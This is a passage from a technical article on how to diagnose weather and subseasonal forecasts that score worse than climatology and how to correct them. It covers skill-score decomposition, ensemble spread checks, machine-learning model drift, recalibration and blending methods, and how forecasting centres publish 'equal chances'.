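If the horizon is defined as the longest lead time at which forecasts beat climatology by a statistically significant margin, a tester can lengthen it by collecting more forecasts. Defining it as the lead time at which the average skill score reaches zero avoids this problem, but that lead time can be very uncertain when skill declines slowly. Breitung and Knüppel's limits for economic forecasts also depended on the choice of test.

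Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies, if the tester treats all the systems alike. The increase from about 20 days in 2012–13 to 30 or 40 days with GEM-2 doesn't establish that forecasts improved by that much, because the variables, references and stopping rules all changed. GEM-2 and GEFS were tested on the same dates and variables against the same reference, so the gap between them is better evidence. A tester would need to correct GEFS using its past forecasts and score it again to show how much of that gap comes from bias that its users could remove.

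## Finding out why a forecast falls below climatology

A negative skill score means that a forecast's faults outweigh its information, but different faults can produce the same score. A model may drift towards its own climate. An ensemble may have too little or too much spread, or its average may keep changing from one forecast to the next after it no longer carries information. A provider may present a single run as if it were certain, and a machine-learning model that runs on its own output may become unstable or too smooth. Sometimes the test is wrong even though the forecast is sound. Testers need to identify the fault, because correcting a different one may barely change the score.

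### Splitting the skill score into parts

In 1988 Murphy published a formula that separates the information in single-valued forecasts from two kinds of fault:

skill score = r² − (r − s_f ÷ s_x)² − (b ÷ s_x)²

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, s_f and s_x are the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes, and b is the bias, the average forecast minus the average outcome. The score uses squared errors, and the reference is the average outcome.

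- **Information, r².** This is the skill the forecasts would have after the best straight-line correction.
- **Amplitude penalty, (r − s_f ÷ s_x)².** Forecast departures from normal should be r times as large as real ones. The penalty is zero at that size and grows if they are larger or smaller.
- **Bias penalty, (b ÷ s_x)².** This is the cost of being too warm or too cold on average.

Under the World Meteorological Organization's rules for testing seasonal forecasts, the *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, forecasting centres report the correlation, the ratio of the standard deviations and the bias at every grid point. Users can then adjust the forecasts for their own region.

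A single model run with no bias and natural variability has s_f equal to s_x, so its skill score is r² − (r − 1)², or 2r − 1, and it needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat climatology. At zero correlation, it scores −1, which means its error variance is twice climatology's. WMO gives the threshold as "approximately 0.5" because its climatology leaves out the year being forecast, which makes climatology's error slightly larger. With 20 years of data, the threshold is about 0.45.

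Suppose a single run for Chicago, three weeks ahead, has a correlation of 0.3 with observed temperatures and is too warm by 0.2 standard deviations, or 2.2°F. The table shows the effect of removing each fault.

| Version | Information | Amplitude penalty | Bias penalty | Skill score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.04 | −0.44 | 13.2°F |
| Bias removed | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.40 | 13.0°F |
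| Departures shrunk to 30% of their size | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 | +0.05 | 10.7°F |
| Both corrected | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | +0.09 | 10.5°F |

The bias is easier to notice, but removing it hardly helps. Nearly all of the loss occurs because the forecast departures from climatology are as large as the real ones but only weakly correlated with them. Testers can detect this by plotting the correlation r and the ratio s_f ÷ s_x against lead time. In a good ensemble average the two fall together, whereas in a single run the ratio stays near 1 as the correlation declines.

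A single run does even worse against the full climatological distribution. If the climate follows a normal distribution and the provider states the run's value as certain, the run needs a correlation above 0.75 to beat climatology on the CRPS. At a correlation of 0.3, its CRPS skill score is −0.67.

### Drift

The sign that a model is drifting towards its own average climate is a bias that is small on the first day, grows with lead time and then levels off.

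Suppose a model's own winter climate in Chicago is 4°F too warm, and its forecasts drift toward that climate, with a bias of 2°F after a week and 3.5°F after three weeks. If the amplitude is right, the skill score is the squared correlation minus a penalty for bias. With a correlation of 0.5 after a week, the score is 0.25 − 0.03, or +0.22. With a correlation of 0.2 after three weeks, it is 0.04 − 0.10, or −0.06. The bias has less than doubled, and most of the drop in skill comes from the lower correlation.

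Testers should calculate the bias separately for each season and region. A model that is 4°F too warm in winter and 4°F too cold in summer has no bias over the year, but the full 4°F bias still adds to its error in each season. Testers also need enough cases. With 20 independent forecasts and a typical error of 11°F, the average error has a standard error of about 2.5°F, so an apparent bias of 2.2°F might be due to chance.

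The best way to confirm that bias is the cause is to estimate it from earlier forecasts only, remove it, and score the system again. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, removing the bias added more than nine days to the horizon for tropical temperature, so bias was a major cause of the early failure there.

### Wrong spread and a wandering average

The easiest starting point for probability forecasts is a system with no information left. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (11°F in Chicago). Roberts and Leutbecher's formula for the expected CRPS of an overconfident system also works here, and climatology scores 1 ÷ √π, or 0.56.

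A forecast that always has the right centre but half the right spread has a typical error of 1 and a spread of 0.5. Its CRPS is √2.5 − 0.5 = 1.08 times climatology's, so its skill score is −0.08. A forecast with twice the right spread is also worse than climatology, with a skill score of −0.16.

Random variation in the ensemble average lowers the skill score more. Suppose the average varies from forecast to forecast with a variance of 0.5, unconnected to the outcome, and the members vary around it with a variance of 0.5. In Chicago, the forecast might centre on 41°F one Christmas and 25°F the next. The two variances add up to 1, the variance of the real climate, so the members pooled over many years look exactly like that climate. But the error of the average has a variance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while the members' variance around the average is only 0.5. The CRPS is 2 − √0.5 = 1.29 times climatology's,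 and the skill score is −0.29.

The main fault is that the forecast's average wanders. Holding the average still, while leaving the spread too narrow, raises the score to −0.02. Widening the spread until it matches the error raises the score only to −0.22.

Even when a sound ensemble has no information about the outcome, its mean varies slightly between forecasts. With m independent members, the variance of the mean is 1/m of the climatological variance. Variation in the mean points to a model fault only if it exceeds this amount without a matching correlation with the outcomes.

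### Telling the faults apart

Four checks together can distinguish these faults, provided that testers make them separately at each lead time.

The total variability of the members, pooled over all forecasts, should equal that of the outcomes, and the spread within each ensemble should equal the typical error of the ensemble average. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (Roberts and Vitart, 2025) treats these as separate requirements. The ensemble with the wandering average, for example, meets the first but not the second.

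A rank histogram counts how often the outcome falls at each position among the sorted ensemble members. In a sound ensemble every position is equally likely, so the histogram is flat. A U shape means that outcomes fall outside the ensemble too often, a hump in the middle means too much spread, and a slope means bias.

A reliability diagram plots how often an event happened against its stated probability. The points of a calibrated forecast lie on the diagonal. If the forecasts vary but contain no information, the points form a flat line at the climatological frequency. The Weather Channel's rain forecasts for day 9 came close to this.

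The table shows the results of the checks for large ensembles with no predictive information. Total variability is relative to that of the real climate, and the error excludes any constant bias. The fourth column gives the share of outcomes below the forecast's 10th percentile and above its 90th, and the fifth gives the forecast probability of an outcome in the warmest third of the climatological distribution.

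| Fault | Total variability | Spread ÷ error | Outcomes in the lowest and highest tenths | Stated chance of the warmest third | CRPS skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10%, 10% | 33% | 0 |
| Warm bias of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 22%, 4% | 53% | −0.12 |
| Half the right spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 26%, 26% | 19% | −0.08 |
| Twice the right spread | 2 | 2 | 1%, 1% | 41% | −0.16 |
| Wandering average | 1 | 0.58 | 23%, 23% | Mostly 5% to 65% | −0.29 |
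| Wandering average, spread widened | 1.41 | 1 | 10%, 10% | Mostly 18% to 59% | −0.22 |
| Single run stated as certain | 1 | 0 | 50%, 50% | 0% or 100% | −1.00 |

The widened forecast is much worse than climatology, even though its rank histogram is flat and its spread matches its error. A tester who made only those two checks would miss the problem. It shows up in the forecast's total variability and in the flat line of its reliability diagram.

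Detecting small faults takes many forecasts. With 107 independent forecasts, about 11 outcomes should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution, give or take 3. If the spread were half what it should be, about 28 would fall in each of the outer tenths, an unmistakable excess. If it were only 10% too small, about 13 would, which is well within the range expected by chance.

### Machine-learning models that run on their own output

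Most machine-learning weather models predict a short step, such as six hours, and then start the next step from the result. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) notes that these models are trained to make one short step well, while users of long-range forecasts need good probabilities weeks ahead. A three-week forecast takes 84 six-hour steps, so an error too small to matter in one step can build up.

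In *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting*, Levang, Bartolić and colleagues (2026) at Salient, which also makes GEM-2, measured this build-up. They trained one model to take steps of 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 hours and ran it from 37 start dates in 2025. Its average CRPS became worse than climatology's after 10 days with one-hour steps and after about three months with 24-hour steps. The model had taken about 240 steps at that point in the first case and about 90 in the second. Each one-hour step therefore added less error than a 24-hour step, but not by enough to offset needing 24 times as many.

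The team also used the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface to measure two kinds of deterioration separately. They measured drift from the average error in each of three latitude bands, so that opposite errors in different bands could not cancel. To detect distortion of the small-scale weather, they compared the strength of small features with that in a reanalysis. The model trained on all the step lengths drifted much less than models trained on one- or six-hour steps alone. But with steps of 6 or 24 hours, it gradually produced too much small-scale variation, which hardly affected the CRPS, so testers who look only at the CRPS can miss this kind of fault.

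In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight models for two years each to see how they fail, and defined three kinds of failure. In a blow-up, the highest or lowest value on the globe grows exponentially. In a loss of seasonality, the model's large-scale departures from climatology become unrealistically large. In a case of excess small-scale energy, features smaller than 400 km are stronger than in the reanalysis. The table gives the number of days before each failure for near-surface temperature.

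| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasonality | Excess small-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM | Over 730 | Over 730 | Over 730 |
| Pangu-Weather | Over 730 | 126 | Over 730 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

Many of these failures come too late to explain poor week-four forecasts, but other variables failed sooner. In AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learning model, the height of the 500 hPa surface had too much small-scale energy after 15 days and blew up at the poles after 21. Testers should therefore check each variable and look at maps and extremes as well as global averages, because a blow-up can begin in a small area.

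Pangu-Weather settled into a state with no seasons, probably because it is not given the date. Two experiments support this explanation. When Lehmann and colleagues retrained a small version of Aurora without the date, it stayed stable but lost its seasonal cycle. When they gave Aurora and AIFS January weather with a June date, both models moved to June conditions within days. Tested against climatology, a model without the date would show a bias that grows as the real season changes.

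A model can remain stable and produce realistic weather for two years without forecasting skillfully. Once a single run has lost the information from its starting state, its squared-error skill score will be close to −1.

Excessive smoothing is the opposite fault. Hou and Wang explain that a model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible futures, which becomes smoother as those futures diverge. *MAUSAM* (2025) assessed machine-learning models during the South Asian monsoon and found that all of them lost small-scale variability in temperature and wind as lead time increased to 15 days.

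Smoothing cannot by itself make a single-valued forecast worse than climatology on squared error. In Murphy's formula, an unbiased forecast that correlates positively with observations has positive skill whenever its standard deviation is less than 2r times that of the observations, where r is the correlation, however smooth the forecast is. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026), two models whose fields closely resembled climatology had typical temperature errors 8.0% and 5.3% lower than climatology's at 10 to 15 days ahead. FuXi had the best average result on every measure except the one for realistic spatial detail. AIFS and Aurora beat climatology at 10 days but not at 15.

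FuXi's good result seems to conflict with its blow-up after five days in the two-year test. One possible explanation is that extreme values in a small area barely affect a global average. The two teams may also have run the model differently.

Smoothing causes failure when providers use the smooth runs as ensemble members, because the members then differ too little. Hou and Wang found that repeatedly running the deterministic part of their model both narrowed the ensemble and added drift, so one model can have two of these faults at once. Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers*, avoided much of the problem by adding random variation inside the model and training it on a version of the CRPS. Their rank histograms became flatter as lead time increased through the medium range.

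### When the test is at fault

If a system has no bias, the right total variability and a spread that matches its error, it should not score clearly worse than climatology, apart from the penalty for a small ensemble. If its score is still negative, the test may be at fault. The climatology may include the outcomes it is meant to predict, or the forecasts and the reference may rely on different observations. A sudden fall in score between one lead time and the next usually has a simpler cause than lost predictability. For example, CustomWeather's scores fell because of a change in data and method.

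The checks can also give wrong results. If testers calculate the variance of m members by dividing by m, they need to multiply the ratio of spread to error by √((m + 1) ÷ (m − 1)). Otherwise, a sound five-member ensemble appears to have 18% too little spread.

Testers can also misjudge an ensemble's spread if they remove its average bias using too few years of reforecasts. If the average includes the year being tested, the forecasts fit the outcomes too closely, and with five years a sound ensemble seems to have 12% too much spread. If the average leaves that year out, the errors grow and the same ensemble seems to have 11% too little. With 20 years, the effect is under 3%. Roberts and Leutbecher show that testers can avoid this problem by subtracting each member's own past average instead of the average of all the members.

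A diagnosis can depend on the sample. Roberts and Vitart examined ECMWF forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects winter weather in Europe. With 100 members and 80 start dates, the ensemble average at some lead times correlated better with the real outcome than with the ensemble's own members. This suggests that the model's signal is too weak, the opposite of an average that varies too much. But some of the daily results combined correlation, spread and variability in ways that would be impossible in an unlimited sample. In a lower-resolution version of the same model, with 10 members and 3,120 start dates, the daily forecasts were well calibrated and the apparent fault disappeared.

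## Correcting, replacing or withholding the lead times that fail

A provider whose forecasts fail the test at some lead times can correct those forecasts, replace them with climatology or stop issuing them. The table lists the options from least to most drastic.

| Option | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bias | Forecasts are too warm or too wet on average | Needs past forecasts from the same model |
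| Shrink by regression | Departures from normal are too large for their correlation with outcomes | Bold forecasts become rare |
| Correct the whole distribution | The spread or shape is also wrong | More quantities to estimate from the same record |
| Blend with climatology | Forecasts are overconfident or sometimes fail badly | Dilutes good forecasts too |
| Combine several models | The models make different errors | Needs past forecasts from each model |
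| Retrain the model | The provider controls the model | Slow, and the result still needs testing |
| Switch to climatology after a tested lead time | Little or no information is left | Loses occasional useful forecasts |
| Issue "equal chances" | One place or season has no signal | Users may misread it |
| Publish nothing | Even climatology would be misleading | Users must find the old records themselves |

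### Removing bias and shrinking the forecast

To remove bias, the provider averages the model's past errors for the same season, place and lead time and subtracts that average from new forecasts. This can add days or weeks of skill where drift is the main fault. But the average is uncertain, by about 2.5°F in the earlier example with 20 forecasts. Correcting a true bias smaller than that uncertainty makes the forecasts worse on average.

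Regression also corrects the size of the forecast's departures from normal:

corrected forecast = observed normal + r × (s_x ÷ s_f) × (forecast − model's normal)

Here r is the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes, and s_x and s_f are the standard deviations of outcomes and forecasts. The corrected distribution has a standard deviation of s_x × √(1 − r²). As r falls to zero, its mean moves to the climatological mean and its spread grows to match climatology's.

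Suppose a single run predicts a Christmas high of 55°F in Chicago. The model's normal high for that day is 35°F, and its highs vary as much as observed highs do. The table compares regression with quantile mapping, which replaces each forecast value with the observed value at the same percentile. If 55°F is the 97th percentile of the model's past forecasts, quantile mapping changes it to the 97th percentile of observed highs, about 53°F.

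| Correlation | Quantile mapping | Regression | Spread after regression | Skill score, quantile mapping | Skill score, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53°F | 51°F | 4.8°F | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| 0.3 | 53°F | 39°F | 10.5°F | −0.40 | +0.09 |
| 0 | 53°F | 33°F | 11°F | −1.00 | 0 |

The skill scores use squared errors. Quantile mapping gives 53°F whether the model's past forecasts were excellent or worthless, because it compares the set of past forecasts with the set of outcomes without matching each forecast to its outcome.

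### The test of quantile mapping

*How Suitable is Quantile Mapping For Postprocessing GCM Precipitation Forecasts?* tested the method, which forecasting agencies were then rapidly adopting, on rainfall forecasts from POAMA, an Australian seasonal forecasting model. Zhao and colleagues found that quantile mapping removed bias very well but could not ensure a reliable ensemble spread or guarantee coherence (skill at least equal to climatology's).

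Quantile mapping tended to produce negative skill where the raw forecasts had no significant positive correlation with observed rain. Even a significant positive correlation did not ensure coherence, which agrees with the result for a correlation of 0.3 in the Chicago example.

An ensemble usually falls short of climatology by less than a single run does, because its average varies less, but it can still score worse than climatology. Quantile mapping would not change the previous section's ensemble with a wandering average, because its pooled members already match the real climate, so the CRPS skill score would stay at −0.29.

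Zhao and colleagues recommend methods that model the relationship between forecasts and outcomes. They demonstrated one, Bayesian joint probability modelling, which produced unbiased, reliable and coherent forecasts from the same model's output. It estimates the joint distribution of past forecasts and observations, then issues the distribution of outcomes given the current forecast. If forecasts and observations are unrelated, that distribution is climatology. Quantile mapping is still reasonable where the correlation is high and the spread is already right, but forecasts at long lead times rarely meet those conditions.

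### Correcting the whole distribution

Some methods correct the probabilities directly. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019) describes one that uses a record of how much probability each past forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If 26% of outcomes fell in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, as happens when the spread is half what it should be, the method multiplies the probability of that tenth by 2.6.

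With enough past cases, the new forecast has a better expected logarithmic score than the original, but it may not beat climatology. Graziani and colleagues point out that a climatological forecast and a perfect weather model can be equally well calibrated. An ensemble with a wandering average and a widened spread also passes this calibration check, so the method would leave it unchanged and its CRPS skill score would stay at −0.22. The correction needs to depend on the current forecast as well as on average past performance.

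Logistic regression can do this. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker, in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, used it to correct forecasts of 12-hour rainfall across the United States, up to six days ahead. They had weekly 15-member reforecasts for the autumns of 1982 to 2001 from two models, ECMWF's 2005 version and a 1998 version of the American GFS. For each rainfall threshold, they fitted

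probability of exceeding the threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), with z = b₀ + b₁ × mean^0.25 + b₂ × spread^0.25

The mean and spread are those of the ensemble's rainfall, and the fourth roots reduce the influence of a few very wet forecasts. If neither the mean nor the spread helps predict rain, b₁ and b₂ should be close to zero and the formula returns the climatological frequency.

The raw forecasts had little or negative skill, even one day ahead. For heavier rain, their scores rose slightly with lead time because the ensemble members were far too similar at first and became more varied later. After correction, both models had positive skill at nearly every lead time. For rain above 1 mm, corrected ECMWF forecasts three to three and a half days ahead were as good as raw ones a day and a half ahead. Corrected forecasts from the old GFS were much better than raw forecasts from the newer ECMWF model.

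The trade-off was lower sharpness, meaning that the forecasts gave high probabilities much less often. Five days ahead, the corrected GFS forecasts of more than 5 mm had almost the same distribution as the climatological probabilities, and a skill score near zero. A good correction should do this when the forecasts contain little information. The test shows that the method works, but it covered only six days, so it doesn't show how much skill the method could recover in week four.

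Using more past cases to correct forecasts helped most for heavy rain. Hamill and colleagues found that two-day ECMWF forecasts of more than 10 mm of rain, when corrected with 20 years of reforecasts, were as good as half-day forecasts corrected with only the latest 30 days. The difference was small for light rain.

### Blending with climatology

A blend is a weighted average of the forecast and climatological probabilities:

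blended probability = w × forecast + (1 − w) × climatology

Blending a forecast with climatology, using a single weight w on the forecast, can recover much of the skill lost to overconfidence. The exaggerated freeze forecast in an earlier example gave chances of 60% and 0% when the true chances were 30% and 10%, and its Brier skill score was −0.25. With climatology at 20% and w = 0.3, the blend gives 32% and 14%, and the skill score rises to +0.06, almost as high as with full recalibration.

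Bröcker and Smith (2008), in *From ensemble forecasts to predictive distribution functions*, fitted the weight on climatology together with corrections to the ensemble's centre and spread, by minimising the logarithmic score over past forecasts. For ten-day temperature forecasts at Heligoland, a German island, the best weight on climatology was only 5.1%, because the other corrections dealt with most of the ensemble's faults.

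Even this small weight on climatology limits the loss when a forecast fails badly. The blend gives the outcome at least 5.1% of the probability that climatology gave it, so its logarithmic score is at most −ln(0.051), or about 3 nats, worse than climatology's.

This limit does not make the forecast coherent, since an average loss of even 0.1 nats would be a clear failure. Keeping the loss below 0.01 nats by this guarantee alone would require giving climatology a weight of 99%. In practice, the protection comes from fitting the weight. Because the fit can put all the weight on climatology, the best blend never scores worse than climatology on the past forecasts used to fit it, although it can on new ones.

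### Combining several models

Averaging the probabilities from several models cancels some of their separate errors. Suppose three models have no information and make independent random errors, and each has a Brier skill score of −0.06. The average of their probabilities has a score of −0.02. If the models all make the same errors, the score stays at −0.06.

In *Multimodel Ensembling of Subseasonal Precipitation Forecasts over North America*, Vigaud, Robertson and Tippett used a form of logistic regression to correct weekly rainfall forecasts for 1999 to 2010 from ECMWF and the American and Chinese national centres. They corrected each model separately, then averaged the models' probabilities for the three rainfall categories with equal weights.

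In weeks three and four, the skill scores of the individual models were near zero or negative almost everywhere. Combining the models removed most of the negative scores, and in weeks one and two the combined forecast was better than the best single model in most places. But its probabilities for weeks three and four stayed close to one third for each category and were not very reliable. Only small areas, such as the East Coast in winter, kept some positive skill. A single forecast for the two weeks together did better than separate weekly ones.

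Vigaud and colleagues fitted each regression to 11 years of three-week windows, or about 33 cases at each grid point. With so few cases, the correction itself may have caused some of the negative scores that remained after it was applied. Averaging would also reduce errors from the correction.

Adding a weaker model doesn't always help. When Hamill and colleagues combined ECMWF and the GFS, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the corrected rain forecasts were no better than those from ECMWF alone.

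### Training a model to settle to climatology

A developer can instead try to make the model's own forecasts settle to climatology. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, notes that a model can be skilful for a few days without its forecasts later settling to climatology, and that the climate they should settle to may be changing.

Schloer and colleagues made two choices that should help at long lead times. They trained ECMWF's subseasonal model on a probabilistic score, which rewards ensembles that are sharp and reliable. They also used 24-hour steps instead of the 6-hour steps of the medium-range version, so that errors build up over fewer steps.

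Their model still did worse than climatology for temperature in the deep tropics. According to Guan and colleagues, even the best probabilistic machine-learning models routinely do worse than climatology at the longer subseasonal lead times, especially outside the tropics. They designed their correction to work with forecasts from any model, so a provider can use both better training and later correction.

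### Why a correction can fail on new data

Every correction learns from a limited record and can mistake chance for a relationship. Suppose a provider fits a straight line to 20 independent years in which the forecasts have no true connection with the outcomes. The line will almost never be exactly flat. On those 20 years it will seem about 5% better than climatology in squared error. For new years, if the forecasts follow a normal distribution, the expected ratio of its squared error to that of climatology estimated from the same years is

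(n − 2) ÷ (n − 3) = 18 ÷ 17 = 1.06

The correction therefore turns a worthless forecast into one that is about 6% worse than climatology. With five unrelated predictors instead of one, the ratio would be 18 ÷ 13, making the forecast 38% worse than climatology.

The next table gives expected skill scores on new data, relative to climatology estimated from the same cases.

| True correlation | Slope known exactly | Slope from 20 cases | Slope from 20 cases, then halved | Slope from 100 cases |
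|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.24 |

With 20 cases, the regression can be expected to beat climatology only if the true correlation is above about 0.24. Halving the slope removes most of the loss when there is no signal and helps slightly at a correlation of 0.3, but at 0.5 it discards useful information. Shrinking the slope is therefore most useful at long lead times, where correlations are low.

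Pooling data from similar places is another way to get more cases. Hamill and colleagues had only 266 past forecasts for each grid point, and few of them included heavy rain. Correcting each point from its own data alone produced patchy maps, with probabilities near zero beside much higher ones. The maps became much smoother when they added data from ten other places with similar rainfall, far enough apart that their errors were mostly independent. However, a correction based on pooled data may not exactly suit any of the places.

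Horat and Lerch tested a more flexible correction, using a type of neural network designed for analysing images. They trained it on ECMWF's reforecasts for 2000 to 2019 and tested it on forecasts for 2020. The table shows ranked probability skill scores before and after the network's correction. The ECMWF forecasts already had the standard correction of their category boundaries.

| Forecast | World, ECMWF | World, network | 30–60°S, ECMWF | 30–60°S, network |
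|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, weeks 3–4 | +0.045 | +0.064 | −0.013 | −0.012 |
| Temperature, weeks 5–6 | +0.002 | +0.026 | −0.047 | −0.031 |
| Rain, weeks 3–4 | −0.004 | +0.024 | −0.003 | +0.024 |
| Rain, weeks 5–6 | −0.019 | +0.010 | −0.014 | +0.010 |

The network raised the rain scores from negative to positive, but its temperature forecasts for the southern mid-latitudes were still worse than climatology. One year contains only 53 weekly forecasts, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance. A provider who checks only the global scores would miss this possible failure.

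Providers should always test a correction on years they did not use to fit it or to make any choices about it. If they try ten corrections and keep the one that scores best on the test years, they have used those years for fitting and need new ones for the final test. The cleanest test is to finalize the correction and then score it on forecasts issued afterwards.

### Switching to climatology

If a corrected forecast still fails, or there are too few past cases to correct it, the provider can issue climatology from that lead time on. Each variable, region and season may need its own cutoff.

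A hard switch can cause a visible jump. Suppose the climatological chance of a freeze is 20%, and the provider shows that figure until day 15, when its own system takes over. A user watching one date sees 20% every day until the date is 15 days away, when the figure may jump to 60%. The user could reasonably think the weather has changed in some important way, when only the method has changed.

A large jump also suggests that the forecasts just before the switch are overconfident. If little information is left on day 15, a well-corrected forecast should already be close to the climatological 20%. Blending avoids the jump by gradually reducing the system's weight. If the raw forecast stays at 60% and its weight falls from 100% on day 10 to 50% on day 15 and zero on day 20, the published chance goes from 60% to 40% to 20%. The provider should estimate the weights from past forecasts and then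 smooth them across lead times, which also makes them less sensitive to random variation.

The replacement has to be an up-to-date climatology. Many centres define three categories from a fixed period and give each a one-in-three chance when they have no signal. If the climate has warmed since that period, equal chances understate the chance of warmth, as they did in the American outlooks of 1995–98. The baseline for WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for June-July-August 2025* (2025) was 1993 to 2009, so equal chances may have been a poor forecast of temperature even where the models added no information.

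### How forecasting centres publish "equal chances"

The Climate Prediction Center's *seasonal Outlook* gives each category a 33.33% probability in regions where no forecasting tool favours above- or below-normal conditions, and labels those regions "EC", for equal chances. In the outlook for June 2026, Collins (2026), a forecaster there, favoured above-normal rain in much of the Southwest and Southeast and a few other areas. Collins gave the rest of the contiguous United States equal chances because the tools disagreed more there.

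Past performance is a safer guide to a forecast's uncertainty than disagreement between models. *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, by Barnston, Li and colleagues, describes how the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI), at Columbia University, switched from one to the other. IRI had used the differences between three models' forecasts of tropical Pacific temperatures to represent uncertainty. From 2007 it used the past errors of their average instead, because the amount of disagreement did not seem to indicate how uncertain a forecast was.

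IRI's forecasters also moved probabilities towards climatology by hand, especially where the models gave unusually strong signals. Between 1997 and 2008, their rain forecasts differed from climatology over only 28% of the land when issued half a month before the season began, and over 20% when issued three and a half months before. For temperature, the shares were 64% and 46%.

This caution kept the average skill for rain just above zero, at 0.006 for the shortest lead time and 0.003 for the longest. Barnston and colleagues shuffled the years 5,000 times to see how often chance would do as well. No shuffle matched the skill at the shortest lead time, and only one exceeded the skill at the longest. But the skill was below −0.01 over nearly as much of the world as above 0.01, so the forecasts did not meet the minimum requirement everywhere.

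Since April 2017, IRI has recalibrated each model's output before combining the models, according to its *Seasonal Climate Forecast*. Its maps are left white where all three categories are equally likely. IRI also publishes verification of its forecasts going back to 1998.

Users can misunderstand a forecast of equal chances. FOX Weather's *NOAA's Climate Prediction Center launches new maps for long-range temperature and precipitation* reports that the labels "A", "B" and "EC" on the American maps confused the public and even meteorologists before a redesign. The article explains "EC" as equal chances of above- and below-average temperatures, which leaves out the near-normal category. White areas can also look like missing data. Printing the three percentages, with the temperatures or rainfall amounts that separate the categories, would make clear that equal chances is a forecast people can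 use.

Publishing nothing is harder to justify, because climatology has value for users such as the contractor deciding whether to protect a site. Withholding a forecast makes sense when it gives a single high temperature three weeks ahead, because users can't see the uncertainty even if the number is the climatological average. It can also make sense where more than a third of past weeks were completely dry, because the boundary of the driest category is then zero and no week can fall below it. Vigaud and colleagues issued no forecast in such cases. ECMWF's forecasts in Horat and Lerch's study used equal chances in very dry areas, but the past frequency of any rain would be more useful there.

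### Labelling the tested skill

Users also need to know how well the forecasts have done at the lead time they are looking at. The Climate Prediction Center's *Monthly to Seasonal Outlooks* run from two weeks to 13 months ahead and come with skill scores. The page for one of the centre's statistical tools, the *Canonical Correlation Analysis (CCA) Tool*, links to skill information separately for each lead time, starting at half a month. This is better than one score for the whole system, although many users won't follow a link.

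The Climate Prediction Center masks some maps of model output to show where the model has had skill, measured by the correlation between past forecasts and observations. Such a mask is safe only if the forecasts in those areas also have the right amplitude.

A short label next to the forecast could give the main result. For week four it might read, "Past forecasts this far ahead were 2% better than the historical average odds (likely range −1% to +5%), based on 1,040 cases." Where the provider has switched to historical odds, the label could read, "We show only the historical odds because our model has not beaten them this far ahead." The provider should base these figures on the forecasts that users receive and update them whenever the model or the correction changes.
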